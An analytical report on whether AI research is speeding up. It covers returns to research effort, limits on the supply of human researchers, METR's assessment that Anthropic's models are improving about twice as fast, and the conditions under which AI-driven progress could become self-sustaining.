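The evidence leans slightly towards falling productivity. A lab's total effort should be compared with gains across the whole training process, and published estimates of those gains give an r between 1.1 and 2.1 if effort triples each year. A correction for scale as large as the one in Davidson's example would lower that range to about 0.9 to 1.6. Chess software, which has by far the best data, has an r of 0.83, but it comes from a small volunteer project that is not much like a frontier lab.

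Estimates of r well above 2 deserve little weight because most of them leave out computing power or understate growth in the number of researchers. Values below about 0.7 are also hard to defend, since they require either very fast growth in effort or a measure of efficiency that ignores most of what labs work on. Between these values, the choice of data changes the estimate by more than the gap between the estimate and 1. Also, r = 1 is the threshold for runaway progress only in the simplest model.

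## Limits on the supply of human AI researchers

If the return to research, r, is close to 1, AI can keep improving at a steady rate only if research effort grows about as fast as efficiency. Frontier labs have increased their staff two- to threefold a year, but the number of computing doctorates from American universities has grown by only about 4 percent a year. The labs make up the difference by hiring from the limited number of people who already work in AI or neighbouring fields.

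### Students and degrees in the United States

Computing departments are awarding record numbers of degrees while admitting fewer students. The table uses figures from the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* for computer science departments in the United States and Canada that answered every year. Different departments qualified at each degree level, so the sizes of the levels can't be compared directly.

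| Stage | 2025 | Change in one year | Change since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New undergraduate majors | 20,664 | −12.9% | +19% |
| Bachelor's degrees | 32,266 | +12.8% | +48.5% |
| Master's degrees | 16,001 | −2.8% | +62.5% |
| New doctoral students | 1,446 | −15.0% | +17.8% |
| Doctorates | 1,351 | +16.1% | +50.6% |

The size of the undergraduate decline is uncertain. The number of new majors rose by 1.2 percent in a broader Computing Research Association count, which included computer engineering and information degrees and a wider group of departments. But the National Student Clearinghouse's *Spring 2026 Enrollment Trends* (2026) found that total undergraduate enrolment in computing fell 8.4 percent at four-year institutions.

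A fall in the number of undergraduates would not necessarily reduce the number of researchers. According to the Computing Research Association's *Bachelor’s Programs*, departments awarded 41,858 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2025. They awarded 1,909 doctorates, so doctoral programmes could double in size and still need only a small share of these graduates.

American universities awarded 2,982 doctorates in computing in 2024, up from 1,988 in 2014, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate and citizenship status*. At that rate, the annual number doubles every 17 years. Doctoral enrolment has grown faster, from 18,174 students in 2020 to 24,010 in 2024, according to the center's *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows* (2026). The number of doctorates should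 therefore stay high for a few years, but the Computing Research Association expects the 2025 drop in new students to reduce it in the early 2030s.

Only some of these graduates specialise in AI. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026) counts 442 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who took jobs in industry, academia or government in 2024, compared with 154 in 2010. Denain and Hutcheson found that 12 percent of Anthropic's openings were for researchers. At that share, a lab that grew 2.5-fold in a year from 5,000 employees would need 900 researchers among its 7,500 hires, about twice the 2024 count. The count is too low, because it omits graduates whose jobs are unknown and many who studied AI in statistics or engineering departments, but several labs are competing for the same people.

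### Europe and China

Europe trains more doctoral graduates in computing than the United States. OECD figures reproduced by Stanford HAI cover information and communication technologies, a category that includes computer science. The nine European countries with published totals awarded 4,220 doctorates in this category in 2023, 9 percent more than in 2022. The table shows the three largest beside the United States.

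| Country | Bachelor's degrees, 2023 | Master's degrees, 2023 | Doctorates, 2023 | Change in doctorates since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 122,814 | 86,301 | 2,874 | +4% |
| United Kingdom | 20,703 | 27,624 | 1,218 | +5% |
| Germany | 21,504 | 12,650 | 1,004 | 0% |
| France | 11,516 | 15,233 | 830 | +13% |

The OECD figures leave out China. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, projected that Chinese universities would award about 77,000 doctorates a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics by 2025, compared with about 40,000 in the United States. These fields include far more than AI, so the projection is only a rough guide to the number of AI researchers. The rising share of NeurIPS presenters who began their careers in China is more direct evidence that the Chinese supply is growing quickly.

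### What limits the number of doctorates

American doctoral programmes have no shortage of applicants. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* reports that international applications rose by 88 percent between 2022 and 2025 and domestic applications by 44 percent. People usually apply to several departments, so the number of applicants rose by an unknown amount. Departments accepted roughly one application in eight in 2025, and the number of new students fell even as applications increased.

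One constraint is the number of professors available to supervise doctoral students. The median department awards about 0.45 doctorates a year for each tenure-track professor. Even if every new graduate became a professor, leaving none for companies, the faculty could grow by at most 45 percent a year. By comparison, a lab that grows 2.5-fold a year expands by 150 percent.

The number of professors is falling. In departments that answered the Computing Research Association's survey every year, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6 percent in 2025 and the number of full professors by 5.4 percent. The departments expect to hire more assistant professors next year. Professors also have heavy teaching loads, with a median of 34 undergraduates each. Falling enrolment might give them more time for doctoral students, but it also reduces the fees that help pay their salaries.

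Training also takes a long time. The departments in the first table have about 10,000 doctoral students in computer science and have recently admitted between 1,400 and 1,700 a year, which implies that the average student stays for six or seven years. A company growing 2.5-fold a year would become 244 times as large in six years. If universities doubled their intake now, most of the extra students would graduate after 2031.

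The United States also depends heavily on foreign students. Temporary visa holders earned 61 percent of its computing doctorates in 2024, and 90 percent of those with definite plans were staying in the country, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*. Temporary visa holders accounted for about 70 percent of the growth in computing doctorates since 2014. If a quarter fewer of them had graduated in 2024, the total number of computing doctorates would have been about 15 percent lower.

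Visa rules could therefore reduce the American supply even if universities had room for more students. The National Student Clearinghouse counted 4.3 percent fewer international graduate students across all subjects in spring 2026 than a year earlier, and 9.2 percent fewer at public four-year institutions. The Computing Research Association lists visa and immigration problems among the likely causes of falling computer science enrolment, but does not estimate their effect.

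Access to computing power affects how well AI researchers are trained more than it affects how many earn degrees. A student can finish a doctorate using small models, but will learn little about the problems that arise when thousands of chips train one model for months. Companies own most of the large clusters, so graduates have to learn much of this after they are hired.

### The job market for new graduates

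Employers expect starting pay for computing graduates to fall, which suggests that labs are not short of such graduates in general. A survey by NACE, an American association of colleges and employers, projected lower average pay for new computer science PhDs in 2026, after a projected fall of 9.2 percent the year before, according to VnExpress' *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026*. Only 150 organisations responded, and frontier labs may pay very differently from most of them.

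Other evidence is mixed. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics reports that among new computing PhDs in the United States with definite plans, the share taking postdocs (temporary research posts) rose by 6 percentage points between 2023 and 2024. That could mean fewer companies were hiring. But industry's share of new PhDs recovered in 2025, and only 0.7 percent of American graduates with known outcomes were unemployed, according to the Computing Research Association.

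Pay for new PhDs is falling while a few researchers receive offers of $100 million, which suggests that labs lack people with proven experience rather than people with degrees. Adding doctoral places would do little to relieve that shortage quickly. Labs may also need fewer beginners because AI systems can now do some of the work beginners used to do. Available analyses of published job openings do not show whether the shortage is limited to experienced researchers, because they do not separate junior research posts from senior ones.

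### Recruiting from other fields

Companies can grow much faster by recruiting people who already have most of the necessary skills. A physicist who knows statistics and programming may need months of retraining instead of six years. Jared Kaplan, for example, was a theoretical physicist before he helped found Anthropic. Neighbouring fields also produce more doctorates between them than computing does, as these American figures from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics show:

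| Field | Doctorates in 2024 | Change since 2014 | Total, 2014–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 2,982 | +50% | 25,289 |
| Electrical and computer engineering | 2,576 | +5% | 27,019 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 2,093 | +12% | 21,976 |
| Physics | 1,794 | −3% | 20,819 |

Recruiting from these fields can produce a one-time surge. If one in ten of the physicists who graduated between 2014 and 2024 moved to AI in a single year, AI would gain about 2,080 people. If one in ten of each later class also moved, it would gain only about 180 a year. To get another 2,080 at once, companies would have to persuade physicists who had already chosen to stay.

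Software engineers are a much larger pool, but the same argument applies to them, and fewer have research experience. Growth through training is slower but can continue as long as universities keep adding places.

Hiring more people from the same field may also lower their average ability. Suppose that a lab could rank everyone in a field and hire from the top, and that ability varied as much as it did among the physicists whom Sinatra and colleagues studied. People in the top 10 percent would be, on average, about two thirds as productive as those in the top 1 percent. A lab that expanded from the top 1 percent to the top 10 percent would therefore have ten times as many researchers but produce only 6.6 times as much research, even if none of them duplicated each other's work.

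Labs cannot rank people this accurately, so their early recruits are probably less exceptional and the decline in average ability smaller. Average ability could rise for a time if high pay attracts strong people who had ignored AI. Lu and colleagues found that computer scientists who switched to AI had published more than most of their peers, which is consistent with this. But such a rise becomes harder to sustain once most of the strong candidates have moved.

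### How long a pool lasts

A simple formula gives the time until a growing workforce would be as large as the pool from which it recruits. If N people work at a company now, and their number grows g-fold a year, it reaches a pool of size S after

years = ln(S/N) ÷ ln(g)

If a company with 5,000 staff grew 2.5-fold a year, its staff would equal a pool of 220,000 people, roughly the number of AI authors and inventors in the United States, after ln(44) ÷ ln(2.5) ≈ 4.1 years. The table repeats the calculation for other pools and growth rates. All the results are illustrative, because they assume that every employee is a researcher and that the pool stays the same size.

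| Pool | 1.5-fold growth a year | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93,000 (American AI authors and inventors with doctorates) | 7.2 years | 4.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 220,000 (all American AI authors and inventors) | 9.3 years | 5.5 years | 4.1 years |
| 523,000 (AI authors and inventors in 21 countries, without China) | 11.5 years | 6.7 years | 5.1 years |

With 2.5-fold annual growth, even a pool ten times as large would last only 2.5 years longer. If training expanded the pool of 220,000 by 5 percent a year, the company would reach its limit less than three months later than if the pool stayed fixed.

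A company would have difficulty hiring well before it had hired everyone in the pool, because many people would refuse to move and others would already work for its rivals. If only a tenth of the 220,000 were willing to join, the company would reach the limit after 1.6 years. Hiring would probably slow gradually as pay rose and recruits became less suitable.

The limit is further away if only research staff are counted. A lab with 1,000 researchers that increases their number 1.5-fold a year would take 13 years to reach 220,000, or nearly eight to reach a tenth of that.

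In one extrapolation of staff trends from autumn 2025, frontier labs would meet no hard limit on hiring before 2033, though they would face shortages of particular skills. By July 2033, OpenAI would have about 1.8 million employees and Anthropic 2.4 million. Each would employ about as many people as Walmart or Amazon does today, and together with Google DeepMind they would employ the equivalent of two thirds of the American technology workforce.

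That conclusion is defensible for employees in general, because a company can hire salespeople and accountants from any industry, but it is much less convincing for researchers. If a lab had 5,000 staff in September 2026 and grew 2.5-fold a year, its staff would match the whole American pool by late 2030. Researchers could not make up a large share of that staff unless the lab recruited far beyond the existing field. The conclusion also depends on the growth rate. If Anthropic tripled its staff every year, it would have more than 9 million employees in 2033, more than the American technology industry has now.

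### When the share of researchers stops rising

Even if companies could retrain anyone as a researcher, the share of people who do research could not exceed 100 percent. That share can rise for a long time, but once it stops rising, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. In Jones's model, the long-run growth rate of technology is then r times the population growth rate.

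Suppose that r is 1, with λ and β both equal to 1, and that people are the only input to research. The number of researchers has been growing by 50 percent a year, so efficiency has also been growing by 50 percent a year and doubling every 20 months or so. The share of researchers then stops rising, and their number grows by 1 percent a year with the population. Progress slows as follows:

| Years after the share stops rising | Annual growth in efficiency |
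|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 50 | 2.5% |
| Long run | 1% |

Most of the slowdown comes in the first five years, even though nobody has left the field. In the long run, efficiency would take about 70 years to double.

How soon this could happen depends on how fast the field grows. Suppose that the world has one million AI researchers and that their share of the population could rise to 1 percent, or about 80 million people today. The field would reach that ceiling in about 11 years if it grew by 50 percent a year, and in about 50 years if it grew by 10 percent a year. The 1 percent ceiling is arbitrary, but raising it tenfold would add only about six years in the faster case.

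More computing power could delay the slowdown. If people account for a third of research effort and experimental compute for the rest, and each can replace the other as in a Cobb–Douglas function, tripling compute every year would still double effort every year with a fixed staff. If people and compute are poor substitutes, the shortage of researchers would hold back progress much sooner. The supply of chips cannot triple every year indefinitely either. The population limit would no longer apply if AI systems could do the research themselves.

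## AI systems as additional research labour

AI systems now do part of the research work at frontier labs, including writing code, running experiments and analysing results, so headcount no longer measures research labour. Suppose a lab employs 1,000 researchers all year while AI makes each of them twice as productive. Its research labour has doubled, but an analyst who counted only people would conclude that ideas had become easier to find.

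Labs pay for this labour mostly by buying computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute running internal coding models over the six months to July 2026. Because a share cannot exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less. Epoch AI has found that researchers' spending on coding agents (AI systems that write and test code with little supervision) was doubling about every month. A year at that pace would multiply spending about 4,000-fold, so it cannot last long. Spending measures only how much AI labour researchers buy, and some of that labour may produce little of value.

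### From more code to more research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

If AI makes coding eight times as fast, research will speed up by less than that, even if the code is just as good, because researchers also choose problems, design experiments and interpret results. A researcher who spends half their time coding would finish a project only 1.8 times as fast, or twice as fast if coding were instant.

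In surveys, workers' estimates of how much AI raises their productivity vary widely. According to Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. Anthropic staff reported a gain of about fourfold in April 2026, when the company introduced its Mythos Preview model. METR (2026) gave little weight to an earlier Anthropic staff survey because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. People also find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds them up.

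### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach is to check whether a lab's models are improving faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

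Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like". METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on headcount, AI use, training compute and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that they could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

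The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared the rate at which Anthropic's score had risen since October 2025 with the earlier rate:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
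| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also unsurprising |

Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

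METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and thought other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. These findings apply to well-specified tasks, which have clear answers, so progress on less structured work may not have doubled.

Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including, according to Mowshowitz, its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help its rivals move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle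 the matter.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

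The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, if AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

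### Other explanations for the speedup

Tadepalli argues that METR gave AI too much credit. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but a lab also needs compute for experiments. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test. A lab that could buy compute at a constant price would want K times as much of it for experiments.

Tadepalli combines the two inputs using Greenblatt's function, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. If both inputs grow by a factor of K, progress becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast, and labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Barlark reports that applying this split to the 80 percent that METR credited to AI gives 44 percent for AI and 36 percent for research compute. The other 20 percent has other causes.

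This is an inference from Anthropic's incentives, and it depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | What would raise AI's part of the split from 55% to about 80% |
|---|---|
| Extra research compute costs the same per unit | The cost of an extra unit rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling |
| Anthropic adjusts its compute quickly | After a year, it has made less than a third of the best adjustment |
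| Labour and compute have similar weights | Labour matters far more than compute |

The first assumption is probably false, as Tadepalli concedes, because a lab that cannot buy enough chips must take them from training or from paying customers. The other two are easier to defend. Allocating compute is one of the main decisions a lab's managers make, so they seem unlikely to go a year without acting, and labs appear to spend more on research compute than on staff. If researchers and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75 percent even when the cost of an extra unit quadruples with each doubling.

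METR's figure and Tadepalli's partly measure different things. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers faster, METR could reasonably credit AI with the progress from those extra chips. Tadepalli's figure is more useful for predicting what would happen if a lab's supply of chips stopped growing.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that a training method, rather than AI labour, may explain why Anthropic's scores on the index began to rise faster in late 2025. OpenAI's scores had a similar change of pace about a year earlier. They began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which companies train to work through problems step by step. Nobody attributed that change to coding agents, which were then too weak.

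Other data fit this explanation. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which were improving two to three times as fast as other models. METR itself allows for other causes in late 2025. A new training method would produce one lasting increase in pace, while AI labour that keeps getting better should make progress speed up again. A single year of faster progress is too little to distinguish the two explanations.

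### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up even when outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power, stop growing. Automating all research would not guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than the labour AI adds.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for it, which follows from Jones's equation with total research effort, R, in place of the number of researchers:

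growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Suppose algorithmic efficiency, A, rises by 1 percent. New ideas then become harder to find, which lowers A's growth rate by β percent. But better algorithms also make AI systems more capable, which adds research effort. If this raises total research effort by x percent, the growth rate rises by λx percent. Progress speeds up if λx > β or, since r = λ/β, if r × x > 1.

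The value of x is the product of two elasticities. One is the response of capability to efficiency, and the other is the response of research effort to capability. The full condition is therefore

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The left side is the strength of the feedback loop. In the simplest model, doubling efficiency doubles research labour, so the two responses multiply to 1 and only r matters. In practice, the response of research effort is the hardest term to measure, because it depends on which research tasks AI can do and whether a shortage of people or compute limits the rest.

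### A threshold of 15 percent per point

Cunningham and colleagues take r to be 1, though it could plausibly be somewhat lower or higher. They define capability as the exponential of a model's ECI score, so each additional point represents the same proportional gain. Epoch AI's data on models' scores and training compute give a response of capability to compute of about 6.5. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, capability responds to efficiency by 6.5 as well. The condition becomes

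1 × (response of research effort to capability) × 6.5 > 1

so the response of research effort must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. In other words, a model that scores one point higher must add about 15 percent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, for example, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 percent more productive.

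For a rough estimate of the actual response, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The newer model scores 16 points higher. Early in 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive, while Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087

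or about 9 percent per point. The strength of the loop is then 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely too high. Staff tend to overestimate their gains, and faster staff raise total research effort by less than their own speedup because experiments still need compute.

The result also depends on r:

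| Return to research (r) | Research effort needed per point | Total increase needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% | 22-fold |
| 1 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 1.5 | 10% | 5-fold |
| 2 | 8% | 3.4-fold |

A true fourfold gain in research effort would pass the threshold if r were above about 1.8.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate the response, using what labs spend on AI labour. A lab can get more of this labour by running more copies of a model or by using a better one. Research from 2023 implies that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 16 to 35 percent more copies. Under the usual cost-share rule, the response of research effort is therefore 0.15 to 0.3 times the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems. If r = 1, that share would have to be about half even using the 0.3 figure, and no share would be high enough using 0.15. OpenAI's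 100-fold increase shows that the share can rise quickly, but the 2023 research is old and covers different tasks.

### What METR's findings imply

METR published its assessment seven weeks after Cunningham and colleagues made their estimate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's assessment to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

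Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If each had contributed half of earlier progress and training compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast for total progress to be twice as fast. Cotra allows for algorithmic progress becoming two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if labour and compute matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the speedup, or fourfold to ninefold. A year of faster progress would have used up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra's final guess is that labour must rise about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about 12-fold.

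Cotra compares this to each researcher having ten days for every day that passes in the outside world, which is more useful than having ten times as many people. But the calculation assumes that research compute did not grow faster than before. If compute rose as much as labour, as Tadepalli expects, two to three times as much of each would be enough for the initial speedup.

Even a tenfold gain in labour would probably leave the average response below the threshold. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, that gain would raise research effort about 3.5-fold. If the models have improved by at least 16 points, this is an average increase of at most 8 percent per point.

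The average could hide a recent rise, though. Staff reported a fourfold gain in April and about a 12-fold gain in November. With the same exponent, the April gain comes to about 5 percent more research effort per point. If Anthropic's models then improved by roughly a point a month, as they had since early 2025, the increase from April to November comes to 9 or 10 percent per point. That would fall short of the threshold if r is 1 but roughly meet it if r is 1.6. These are informal self-reports, so the numbers are only illustrative.

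A feedback loop too weak to cross the threshold can still double the pace of progress, so a doubling does not prove that Anthropic has crossed it. Suppose the loop has a strength of 0.5 and outside inputs keep growing as before. Each gain in efficiency then leads to a second gain half as large, which leads to a third half as large as the second. The total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2, so progress eventually settles at twice its old pace. If algorithmic progress settled at three times its old pace, the strength would be about 0.67. The loop could be stronger than this if progress is still speeding up, or weaker if extra research compute or new training methods caused much of the change.

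METR's findings therefore make a strong feedback loop more plausible, but they don't establish whether its strength exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues note that in August 2025, experts gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, while experienced forecasters gave 8 percent. An acceleration of this size at one leading lab by late 2026 is a reason to raise those odds.

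### Cotra's extrapolation and Naam's doubts

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Better models would speed up the researchers, who would produce still better models sooner. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year. But the extrapolation requires either a loop strength above 1 or outside inputs that grow faster and faster, and at a strength of 0.67 the feedback would level off.

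The technology writer Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself. He expects AI to progress very fast compared with other technologies, but argues that returns are diminishing sharply despite impressive gains. He thinks keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed merely to avoid a slowdown.

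Naam's estimate is much lower than the 0.56 from the fourfold survey result. With Cunningham and colleagues' values for the other two terms, Naam's range implies that AI raised research effort only 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold over the 16 points. Cotra's tenfold gain in labour would imply an increase of about 3.5-fold. Most of the disagreement could therefore come from different views of how much AI has already helped.

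Naam, writing less than six weeks before METR's assessment, saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's evidence weakens that part of the argument, but a doubled pace is still far from runaway. Naam also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and calls for better data.

### The quality of AI's research ideas

For a researcher to become ten times as productive, AI has to remove at least 90 percent of the time the work used to take. Faster coding alone is unlikely to be enough, so AI would also have to help choose which ideas to pursue and judge whether they had worked.

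Some evidence suggests that AI systems can add to research labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, with more than 100 language-processing researchers, in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones. They also cite an Anthropic comparison of human and AI decisions during AI research. Mythos Preview's choices beat those of human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. But a good rating for a proposal is weaker evidence than a successful experiment, and choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than starting a promising new one.

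Tests of whole projects have been less encouraging. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra found weaknesses in both judgement and execution when AI systems attempted four research projects on their own. Results on narrower tasks are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in the documents companies publish with new models, AI generally beats people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem but solves few complex debugging problems. They caution that benchmark questions differ from the problems in training real language models.

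AI may therefore speed up some parts of research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are cheap to verify, such as making a model run faster, and smaller gains where testing is expensive, such as designing a new kind of network. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each account for half the cost. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total cost falls by 45 percent. Even if that process became free, the total would fall by only half. Progress would speed up for a while, then slow again unless AI also learned to improve the other process.
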